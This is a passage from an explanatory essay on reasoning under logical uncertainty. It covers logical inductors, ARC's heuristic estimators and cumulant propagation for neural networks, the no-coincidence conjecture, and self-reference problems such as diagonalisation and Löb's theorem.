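exists for every φ. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high, and it would gain at least 20 cents every time.

The limiting prices are also coherent, so P∞(φ) = 1 whenever the axioms prove φ. If they were incoherent, some trader could repeat the same profitable trade every day.

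If the axioms leave a sentence φ undecided, its limiting probability P∞(φ) lies strictly between 0 and 1. If it fell to 0, a trader could buy one share of φ for 50 cents or less, another for 25 cents or less, another for 12.5 cents or less, and so on. The trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for at most $1, and since the axioms never refute φ, there would always be a plausible world in which all the shares pay.

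A stronger version of this result covers infinite lists of axioms and repairs the failure of Solomonoff induction on Peano arithmetic. For any list of sentences that a program can generate and that is consistent with the existing axioms, there is a fixed number ε > 0 such that the limiting probability that the first n are all true is at least ε for every n. A reasoner can therefore start without the axioms of arithmetic and take them as given later. The limiting prices can also serve as a predictor of data. Represent a stream of bits by symbols that the axioms do not mention, and for some constant C > 0,

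P∞(x) ≥ C · M(x)

for every string of bits x, where M is Solomonoff's formula.

Results by Mercier and colleagues imply that coherent prices cannot satisfy the Gaifman condition if a program can approach them. Checking every instance of a general claim therefore need not bring the claim's price to 1.

### Prices before the answers arrive

Demski's process already converged to coherent probabilities, but convergence alone does not make them useful while a computation is still running. The more valuable results concern an infinite sequence of claims φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a fast program can write down but perhaps not check. They describe how Pₙ(φₙ), the price of the nth claim on the nth day, behaves as n grows.

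If every claim in the series is a theorem, then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1,

however long the proofs are. If the axioms refute every claim, the price goes to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues call this provability induction. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this as a general rule. They can prove each case by running the program to the end. The price of "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1 by day n, although the run may last far longer. If it did not, a trader could repeatedly buy a cheap share, wait for the proof and collect the difference. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

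The lottery algorithm of *Inductive Coherence* had this property too, but a logical inductor's prices reflect a much wider range of relations between claims. For example, suppose a fast program lists groups of seven sentences, and the axioms prove that exactly three in each group are true. The sum of the nth group's seven prices on day n then approaches 3 as n grows, even when nothing indicates which three are true.

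The theorems about halting apply the same idea to programs. Suppose a fast program can write down the programs m₁, m₂, m₃, … and their inputs x₁, x₂, x₃, …

- If every mₙ halts on xₙ, then Pₙ("mₙ halts on xₙ") → 1.
- If the axioms prove that no mₙ halts on xₙ, then Pₙ("mₙ halts on xₙ") → 0.
- If no mₙ halts on xₙ, whether or not the axioms prove it, then Pₙ("mₙ halts on xₙ within f(n) steps") → 0 for every computable function f.

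A program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic shows why the last case is separate. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never halts, but Gödel showed that arithmetic cannot prove this. The inductor's probability that the search ever succeeds therefore stays above zero, even in the limit. But its probability that the search succeeds within f(n) steps goes to zero, however fast f grows. This is consistent with Turing's proof that no method gives a correct verdict on every program, because an inductor never gives a final verdict on a particular program.

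For claims with no usable pattern, the price approaches their frequency of truth. To state this exactly, let w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on be weights between 0 and 1 with an infinite total, which a fast program can calculate from the prices so far. A weight of 1 selects a claim and a weight of 0 ignores it. Let Thm(φ) be 1 if φ is a theorem and 0 if the axioms refute it. The claims are pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such choice of weights,

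[w₁Thm(φ₁) + … + wₙThm(φₙ)] / [w₁ + … + wₙ] → p.

This means that no fast method can pick out a subset with a different share of truths. For such claims, Pₙ(φₙ) converges to p, which gives the 10% for distant digits of π, assuming those digits are pseudorandom in this sense. Together with the results about logical relations, this theorem answers the question MIRI posed in April 2016, whether a single algorithm could do both.

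Garrabrant and colleagues extended the result to claims that come in ever larger blocks, as in the example where each coin toss called for ten times as many predictions as the last. The share of true claims never settles in such a sequence. The price still approaches 50%, because the extended theorem considers only selections in which each bet is settled before the next is placed.

Such blocks also limit what anyone can prove about calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims are true. Suppose an inductor gives infinitely many claims in the series probabilities between a and b, and the axioms settle all of these claims. If the share that are true converges, its limit lies between a and b. If the share never converges, it still comes arbitrarily close to that range again and again. In the meantime, the match can be very poor. If a billion claims all depend on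 the same unpredictable digit, a reasoner is right to give each of them 50%, but either all of them will be true or all will be false.

### No deadline

These theorems all describe limits. When Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, there is some day after which the error stays below 1%, but the theorem does not specify which day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor would still satisfy the criterion if all its prices on day 23 were replaced with zeros. The same is true of any finite number of days, so the criterion alone implies nothing about the quality of the beliefs on a particular day. In one of their illustrations, an inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works gives ψ a probability of 1% on day 17 and "φ and ψ" a probability of 12%. Dividing 12% by 1%, as the standard formula for conditional probability requires, would make φ 1,200% likely given ψ.

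Better engineering cannot fully remove this problem. Suppose a program could calculate, for every theorem and every margin of error, a deadline after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. Someone could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while checking whether its price is outside any margin after the deadline for that margin. The search would find a proof of any theorem, and the price of any other sentence would settle below $1 and eventually fail the check. This would decide which programs halt, which no program can do, so no program can calculate such deadlines for all theorems. Useful bounds may still be possible for narrower classes of claims, and Garrabrant and colleagues list the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence as an open question.

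The algorithm is also impractically slow, with a running time that Garrabrant and colleagues call "abysmal". To set one day's prices, it tries one list of prices after another and checks each against every way of labelling the traded sentences true or false. With 100 sentences there can be 2^100 labellings, or about 10^30. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), the short version of the work, adds that the algorithm's belief updates are not very transparent. A price moves because the balance among many traders has changed, so no simple rule like Bayes' theorem describes how one new fact should alter one belief.

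Logical induction also has no method for choosing what to think about. In the earlier example, an agent has to choose between quicksort and mergesort for a particular set of data. An inductor would eventually assign a sensible probability to "quicksort is faster on this data", but the agent could not direct more computation to that question and would have no rule for when to stop thinking and pick an algorithm.

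### Are long-run guarantees worth having?

One of the Open Philanthropy reviewers thought that asymptotic results, which describe what happens as time grows without limit, were the wrong thing to worry about. The reviewer was assessing *Inductive Coherence*, since MIRI had not yet published logical induction, but the objection applies to both. The reviewer wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, and suggested work on Q-learning as a better model for research. In Q-learning, a program learns from rewards how valuable each situation is. The method systematically overestimates these values, so researchers developed double Q-learning, which corrects the error and improved the performance of real systems. The reviewer added that a system that misses some patterns could be perfectly safe if it is suitably uncertain about what it cannot prove.

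Soares agreed that this kind of research is a good place to focus effort, but thought that the machine learning community was well placed to do it and that MIRI would add less there. Soares guessed that the real disagreement was about whether dedicated research could change how people build AI as much as the move from expert systems to deep learning did, and whether such a change was necessary. Another reviewer complained about exponential running times. Soares replied that the existing ideals of induction are not computable at all, so even a doubly exponential algorithm is progress.

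This explains why MIRI chose the work, but it does not answer the objection. An inductor can satisfy the criterion even if it performs terribly for any finite number of days, so the criterion does not help in judging a system on a given day. Garrabrant and colleagues offer a better defense by comparing logical induction with Solomonoff induction. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, but its scheme of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalizing complexity is common in statistics and machine learning. They hope that a market of traders who correct one another's inconsistencies will lead to useful methods in the same way. The comparison shows that an unusable ideal can share its structure with practical tools, but it does not show that the ideal helped anyone find them.

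Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm so that a program can compute its probabilities and no efficient trader can exploit them. Ten other properties that they wanted in a good reasoner followed from these two requirements, including some about its beliefs about itself and its trust in its later beliefs. This is also evidence that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is. The evidence would be stronger if the properties held by a known time, and Garrabrant and colleagues accept that readers may disagree about how well the algorithm achieves them.

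### From beliefs to choices

In the survey *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) suggests using logical induction when programs that can read each other's source code must each decide whether to cooperate. One known design cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate, so it has no basis for a decision until it finds that proof. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability to the other program cooperating and revise it while the search continues. Levine uses the 2016 logical induction criterion unchanged and does not address running time.

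Even a good probability estimate for that sentence does not determine what the agent should do. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach from beliefs to decisions. Its agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each one, it picks an option, states how much reward it expects, and then receives the actual reward. For example, it might choose between a sure 15 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if some distant digit of π is a 7. The agent only needs to estimate the reward from its own choice, not assign a probability to every sentence of arithmetic.

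Hypotheses take the place of traders. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each problem and predicts the reward for choosing it. The theory sets two conditions for a rational agent. First, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it by choosing the options it recommends. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

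Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer show how to build such an agent with a series of auctions. Each hypothesis has some money and bids for the right to make the next decision, up to the reward it promises. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses money until it can no longer win, but small regular payments eventually give it another chance.

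An agent that meets these conditions learns to value a pseudorandom lottery at its average payout. It would come to value the ticket on the digit of π at 10 cents and take the sure 15 cents. The theory supplies the rule for choosing that logical induction lacks, and the agent does not first need a full set of beliefs about mathematics. But the theory's guarantees also concern the long run, and they do not establish how good any particular decision will be.

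## Can a computation's result be estimated without running it or proving anything?

A logical inductor learns to assign high probability to a kind of claim after many earlier claims of that kind have turned out to be true. Mathematicians also have a quicker method, which is to estimate a quantity from its definition, before seeing any results and without a proof. Since 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, has tried to turn this practice into exact rules. Such rules would be a second way to fill the first gap, the lack of any account of what to believe about an unfinished computation.

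### The presumption of independence

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 17 and 19. The twin prime conjecture states that there are infinitely many of them. It was still unproved in September 2026. The closest result at that time, according to Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026), was that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186.

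Estimating how common twin primes are is much easier. A whole number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x up to one million gives about 6,250 pairs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) names the assumption behind this calculation. If we know nothing about how two events are related, we multiply their probabilities, and we revise the answer if we later notice a relation.

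Whether x is prime affects the chance that x + 2 is prime. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is prime then x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. A prime x above 3 is also not a multiple of 3, which lowers the chance that x + 2 is not a multiple of 3 from 2/3 to 1/2, a factor of 3/4. The factor for 5 is 15/16, and the factors for larger primes get closer to 1. Together these corrections multiply the estimate by about 1.32, which raises it to 8,250. The true number of pairs up to one million is 8,169.

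The same reasoning can fail completely. It also predicts, with probability 1, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in these estimates. One is chance. The method predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, but finding none or three would not be surprising. The other is the possibility that someone will notice a new relation, which the probabilities don't account for.

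The method works on programs as well. The program SHA-256 scrambles its input into 256 bits that look random. Does any 256-bit input produce all zeros? There are far too many inputs to try. If each one independently has a chance of 2^(−256), the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 2^(−256))^(2^256) ≈ 1 − 1/e,

or about 63%. A logical inductor could in time learn to trust arguments like these, but the argument about twin primes would not by itself move its price for the conjecture.

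Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They caution against taking this figure too seriously because, without exact rules, they could not rule out their own bias or count how often such arguments support false conclusions.

### What a heuristic estimator should do

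A proof checker reads a claim and a proposed proof, and it gives no verdict unless the proof is valid. Christiano and colleagues want a program that always gives an answer. Their heuristic estimator takes a quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ (π stands for an argument here, not the number) and returns a best guess, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). It needs a set of arguments because a later one can undermine an earlier one. They list six properties that it should have:

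- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates add up, so that Ẽ(aX + bY) = aẼ(X) + bẼ(Y) for any constants a and b.
- Someone who has a proof that X is at least 0 can supply it as an argument, and the estimate of X then stays at or above 0 whatever other arguments arrive.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, then Ẽ(XY) = Ẽ(X)Ẽ(Y).

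In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. One simple candidate, which returns the midpoint of the range in which X provably lies, fails in the following case. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. The candidate then estimates each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) as 1/2, so its estimates add up to 2. The products themselves add up to 1, because exactly one of them equals 1 and the others equal 0.

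Another candidate applies the presumption of independence at every step of a calculation. Christiano and colleagues try it on a small circuit with three input bits, whose last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates does. The method gives each earlier gate a 3/8 probability of outputting 1, so it estimates the circuit's probability of outputting 1 as 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%. The correct figure is 25% (two of the eight possible inputs), because the two gates share an input and usually have the same output. An estimator can do better by tracking correlations. The best one Christiano and colleagues could devise accepts advice about which correlations to track, but it often returns "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

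They entirely gave up the natural goal that a valid argument should never make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has moved the estimate further from it. A person who chooses which true facts to present can therefore mislead even an ideal estimator.

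This makes it hard to say which arguments an estimator should accept. Christiano and colleagues ask that a good argument, once written out formally, keep the estimate near the value it gives even when someone adds misleading arguments. Existing models of the primes lack this protection. The best-known model treats each number x as prime at random with probability 1/ln x. Someone who may first prove any property of the primes and then treat them as a random set with that property can reach any conclusion.

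ARC's later paper *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the condition that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimates for some class of quantities were 10% too low on average, it should already have raised them.

### From one neuron to a network

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a shift to a more measurable goal. ARC wants to estimate a neural network's average output more accurately than it could by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

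The smallest case is a single artificial neuron. A common type, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose z follows the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Calculus gives the average output exactly:

∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

One could also draw 10,000 random values of z and average the outputs. The output has a standard deviation of about 0.58, so the typical error is 0.58/√10,000, or about 0.006. Reducing that error tenfold takes a hundred times as many samples.

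The average output of a neuron in the second layer depends on how the neurons in the first are related. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard Gaussian inputs. One first-layer neuron receives x₁ and another receives 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, which is also a standard Gaussian, so both have an average output of 0.399. The task is to estimate the average output of a third neuron, which receives the first output minus the second, a difference whose mean is 0.

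The two outputs each have a variance of 0.341. If they were independent, their difference would have a variance of 0.682 and a standard deviation of 0.826. Treating the difference as Gaussian then gives an estimate of 0.826 × 0.399, or 0.329, for the third neuron's average output. But the first two neurons both depend on x₁, and their outputs have a covariance of 0.180, which reduces the variance of the difference to 0.322 and the estimate to 0.227. The true average is 0.178. Most of the remaining error comes from treating the difference as Gaussian, when it is exactly 0 about 35% of the time because both neurons output 0.

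Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution in increasing detail, and they let us add such corrections one at a time. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. In the example, including the fourth-order cumulant of the difference lowers the estimate from 0.227 to 0.206.

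The covariance of X and Y is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], where E stands for the average, so assuming it is zero means estimating E[XY] as E[X]E[Y]. Setting every cumulant above some order K to zero extends the presumption of independence by treating the neurons as having no relations beyond those already tracked.

Cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced for arithmetic circuits, carries these numbers forward from the inputs to the output. Multiplying by a layer's weights changes the cumulants in a way that a simple formula gives exactly. The ReLU step is harder. The algorithm replaces the function with a sum of Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials suited to Gaussian inputs, and keeps the first few terms. In the example, this gives the covariance of the two outputs as a series that begins

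0.6/4 + 0.6²/(4π) + …

These two terms already come to 0.179, against the exact 0.180.

### Beating sampling on wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) showed how far this method can go. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a neural network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The MLPs in the paper take n numbers, pass them through L hidden layers of n neurons each and return n numbers. Their weights are drawn at random from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and their inputs are standard Gaussians. The algorithm receives the weights of one network and has to estimate that network's average output over all inputs.

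Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to bring the mean squared error down to ε². Each run takes about n² multiplications per layer, so the total time grows as n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about networks of a fixed depth, with the error averaged over the random choice of weights:

- A version of cumulant propagation reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², which matches sampling.
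- If ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², a second version takes time of order n/ε², which is faster than sampling by a factor of n.

The second version gives the same estimates as the first but stores its large tables of cumulants in compressed form. Both proofs assume that the neurons' activation function is a polynomial, which excludes ReLU, and that ε shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Wu and colleagues believe more work would extend the proofs to other functions.

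This is possible because the network is wide. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the network's width, so with K = 3, doubling the width divides the error by about eight. The covariance between two different neurons is typically of order 1/√n, so the dropped terms of the series matter less as the network widens. A neuron's variance does not shrink this way, so the algorithm treats powers of a single neuron's output separately and, for odd K, also tracks one extra total. When Wu and colleagues removed these two adjustments, the error stopped falling with width.

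Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. To find the true averages, they ran each network on 2^34 (about 17 billion) random inputs. At width 256, their best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four, though some four-layer cases exceeded 100. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard improvement on sampling that spreads the inputs more evenly, gained a factor of only about 1 to 10. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In the current code, minor operations take up most of the running time, but the researchers expect better engineering to fix this.

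The theorems describe behavior in the limit, as the theorems about logical induction do. But the experiments measure a fixed algorithm's error on a network of a given size, which is closer to what the Open Philanthropy reviewer asked of MIRI.

The advantage is largest for rare events. To test this, Wu and colleagues changed the last activation so that it outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, which makes the average output a small probability. They gave sampling about as much computing as their own algorithm used, enough for 5,695 runs. An event with a probability well below 1 in 5,695 will probably not occur in any run, and sampling then does worse than guessing zero. The algorithm's relative error stayed under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower than that, around 1 in 570,000, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times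 lower.

### Deep, narrow and trained networks

Errors build up from layer to layer. With eight hidden layers at width 256, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network of depth L and width n, the mean squared error relative to the variance of the output is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. A deeper network would then have to be wider to keep the same accuracy. They do not know whether any method of this kind can match sampling as depth grows without limit. The question is also open for a fixed-width network as the required error keeps shrinking.

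The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made the problem of depth into a public contest. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that the methods in the paper "break down as the depth grows" and that ARC is very confident they can be improved. The warm-up used networks 256 neurons wide with 8 layers, and the first main phase raised the depth to 32. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the second phase used networks 1,024 neurons wide with 16 layers and closed on 17 October 2026. Published entries may be a poor guide to what contestants achieved. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey, reports that one entrant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented.

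Trained networks are harder to estimate, because training selects weights that random drawing would almost never produce. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples, possibly because the guarantees cover only random weights and the imitator's weights soon stop being random. The researchers suggest treating a trained network's weights as a structured part, which training has selected, plus a random part, but so far this is mostly a plan. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

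### Does every surprising fact have an explanation?

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) matching sampling principle is the conjecture that reasoning from structure can always do at least as well as sampling. If the conjecture is right, every neural network or other program with adjustable parameters has an explanation, not much longer than its list of parameters, that lets an estimator match the accuracy of sampling in about the same time. The explanation is for an algorithm to use, and people may find it as incomprehensible as the network itself.

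The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must never rely on unchecked cases resembling checked ones. Suppose a rough argument gives 0 as a program's average output, and the program then outputs 1 on each of a hundred n-bit inputs. Sampling would give an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the hundred observed 1s and keeps the estimate of 0 for the other inputs. This seems perverse if the program always outputs 1, but ARC believes that there would then be a short explanation why, and the estimator would return 1 once it had that explanation.

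ARC's argument for the principle uses a circuit with 100 input bits. A rough calculation puts its average output at 0.50, but the true average is 0.49, a difference that about 10,000 samples would reveal. The difference may arise because parts of the circuit share inputs and are therefore correlated. If an explanation identifies this correlation, the estimator can correct for it without running the circuit. Or it may be that only ten of the bits affect the output, and by chance slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations produce a 1. Then the explanation only has to identify the ten bits, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations, which takes less computation than sampling.

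As first stated, the principle had a loophole, since the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closed it by giving the program a second, randomly chosen input and requiring good estimates on average over that input, which leaves far too many answers to write down. In another version of the principle, a second algorithm could build the explanation by tracking a network's training, in about the time the training takes. Studying only the finished network may not be enough, because most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient algorithm can extract more from its code than from its outputs.

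Wu and colleagues call the general conjecture bold. It would mean, for instance, that we could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules of chess and the strengths of the programs' strategies, without having them play.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, we would expect somebody to be able to explain why. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a statement about reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

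To see how surprising this would be, take n = 10. Just over a million inputs (2^20) end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of them would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The probability of getting none is about e^(−1,024), or 1 in 10^445. For general n, it is about e^(−2^n). Some circuits do have the property, but for a reason, such as one that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

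The computational no-coincidence conjecture is that some fast checking program accepts every circuit with the property when given suitable advice of reasonable length for that circuit, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever advice it gets. ARC first tried a simpler coincidence, a circuit that outputs 1 on every input, but a checker could satisfy that version by running the circuit on a few random inputs, without any explanation.

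The 99% threshold matters because if the checker had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would amount to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever a search problem has no solution, there is a short proof of that fact. Most complexity theorists think that claim is false. ARC's weaker version allows the checker to make occasional mistakes, as a heuristic argument would. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. ARC also says a refutation might lead it to stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense. Other researchers are divided over the intuition behind the conjecture.

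Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of the conjecture for random neural networks. They first needed to know which networks behave like random functions, because in other networks a strange output might not be a coincidence. Using an approximation for very wide networks, they found that the neurons must apply a nonlinear function whose average over a standard Gaussian is zero. Ordinary ReLU does not meet this condition because its average is 0.399. They take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

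### The best guess a fast program can make

A different approach judges estimates only by their accuracy, without requiring reasons for them. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, starts with a random source of problems, such as yes-or-no questions of growing size. A fast program that gives each question a probability is optimal if no other fast program has a noticeably lower mean squared error. Suppose a fast program can solve half of the questions, and for the rest no fast program can do better than use the fact that 30% of the answers are yes. An optimal estimator then gives 0 or 1 for the first half and about 0.3 for the rest. Its mean squared error is half of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.105. Kosoy proves that such estimators exist in some settings and that they obey close analogues of many laws of probability.

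This approach defines a best guess without defining an argument, a relation or an explanation, and it permits sampling. But it applies only to a whole family of problems. For a single question such as the twin prime conjecture, either the program that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" is right, and both are very fast, so the best guess by this standard is the true answer. A heuristic estimator is supposed to handle such questions one at a time and to change its answer when somebody notices that x + 2 is odd. So far, the strongest results of ARC's approach also concern averages over a family, since Wu and colleagues prove their error bounds for typical random weights and not for every network.

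## What goes wrong when a reasoner predicts its own beliefs and outputs?

When a reasoner predicts its own output, the prediction may help determine the output. This can make every possible prediction wrong, and more computing time does not help. The problem does not usually arise with other computations, because estimating a result has no effect on it. For example, the 87,653rd digit of π stays the same whatever anyone believes about it.

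### A program that contains its own text

It may seem that no program could contain its own full text, since the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on forever. A program avoids this by storing part of its text and rebuilding the rest. The following instruction does the same in English:

Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

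Anyone who applies the instruction to the quoted phrase writes out the whole line above. A version in the programming language Python is

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The first half stores a template under the name s. The second half prints the template, replacing %r with a quoted copy of the template and %% with a single percent sign. The output is the program's own text, character for character. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine.

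A program that can rebuild its own text can also do other things with it. Stephen Kleene proved a general version of this in 1938, the recursion theorem. As Keller (2010), in *The Recursion Theorem*, states it, for any program R that takes two inputs there is a program S that takes one, such that

S(x) = R(x, the text of S).

For example, if R multiplies a number by the length of a text, S multiplies its input by the length of its own text. If R instead runs whatever program it receives, S starts a copy of itself on the same input, that copy starts another, and so on, so S never outputs an answer. A reasoner therefore can't find out what it will output by first running itself in full.

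### The contrary program

Let H be a program that reads another program's text and predicts whether it will output 0 or 1. By the recursion theorem, there is a program N that obtains its own text, runs H on it, and outputs the opposite of H's prediction. H therefore fails on N, either by predicting the wrong output or by never answering, in which case N never finishes either. This way of building a program or sentence that reverses a prediction about itself is called diagonalisation.

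The argument requires only that N can run H, so it applies whether H searches for proofs, uses a neural network or follows a rule of thumb. Making H toss coins doesn't help much either. If H predicts 1 with probability q, and N's run of H uses separate tosses, H is right with probability 2q(1 − q), which is never more than one half. If H instead gives a probability p that the output will be 1, a similar program can output 1 exactly when p is below 0.5. H's squared error is then at least 0.25, and equals 0.25 only when p is 0.5.

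An outsider can easily predict N by running H and reversing the answer. H could also predict N if N were limited to a million steps and H ran for longer, because H could then run N to the end. A reasoner whose output depends on its own prediction can't check the output first, because it has to make the prediction before it can produce the output.

An Open Philanthropy reviewer expected real agents to rely on heuristics. Soares replied that diagonalisation "isn't specific to logic-based systems", and that if the heuristics approximate something that wouldn't work, the approximation probably won't work well either. The contrary program, which does the opposite of what a given predictor says it will do, supports the first claim by showing that every predictor fails on some program. It gives only limited support to the second, because it doesn't show that such failures are common or serious.

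Another reviewer thought self-reference would probably cause no trouble for reasoners that use probabilities and judge their own reliability by the kinds of evidence people use. Soares mostly agreed, and observed that people more or less trust themselves most of the time. MIRI wanted to formalize that intuition and find out what distinguishes reliable self-reference from the kind that fails.

### What a theory cannot prove about itself

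Sentences of arithmetic can refer to themselves in much the same way as a quine, because numbers can encode sentences. Gödel built a sentence that is true exactly if Peano arithmetic does not prove it. He used it to derive the second incompleteness theorem, which states that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. If □A means "Peano arithmetic proves A", then the unprovable statement is "not □(0 = 1)". The same holds for stronger theories, as long as a program can list their axioms.

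The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts what came next. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite kind of sentence, one that is true exactly if Peano arithmetic proves it. Three years later Martin Löb answered with a more general theorem:

If Peano arithmetic proves □A → A, then it proves A.

Here □A → A means "if Peano arithmetic proves A, then A is true". Henkin's sentence satisfies this implication by definition, so by the theorem, Peano arithmetic proves the sentence. The theorem is surprising because anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic accepts □A → A for every sentence A, yet Peano arithmetic can prove the implication only when it also proves A.

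Löb's proof relies on three facts about Peano arithmetic:

- If it proves A, it also proves □A, because it can check the proof.
- It proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B.
- It proves that □A implies □□A.

Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* uses "I am Santa Claus" as the sentence A. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves □A → A, and let S be a sentence equivalent to "if Peano arithmetic proves S, then I am Santa Claus", written □S → A.

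1. If Peano arithmetic proves S, it also proves □S. Together, S and □S give A, so it proves A. The three facts allow Peano arithmetic to carry out this argument itself, so it proves □S → □A.
2. Combining this with □A → A gives □S → A.
3. But □S → A is equivalent to S, so Peano arithmetic has proved S.
4. It can check that proof, which gives □S. With □S → A, this gives A, "I am Santa Claus".

The construction of S is legitimate, so the nonsense must come from the assumption that Peano arithmetic proves □A → A. Gödel's second theorem follows if we let A be "0 = 1". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it does not prove 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it does not prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. That sentence amounts to the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent. A reasoner that accepts only what it can prove therefore cannot accept the general claim that whatever it proves is true.

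### A sentence about its own probability

A reasoner that uses probabilities can be unsure about itself, which might seem to avoid the problem. But let L be the sentence "my probability for L is below 0.5", and suppose that the reasoner is coherent and always knows its own probabilities exactly. If P(L) is 0.3, the reasoner is certain that P(L) is below 0.5. It is then certain that L is true, so P(L) should be 1. If P(L) is 0.5 or 0.7, the reasoner is certain that L is false, so P(L) should be 0. In general,

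P(L) < 0.5 ⇒ P(L) = 1, and P(L) ≥ 0.5 ⇒ P(L) = 0,

and no number satisfies both conditions.

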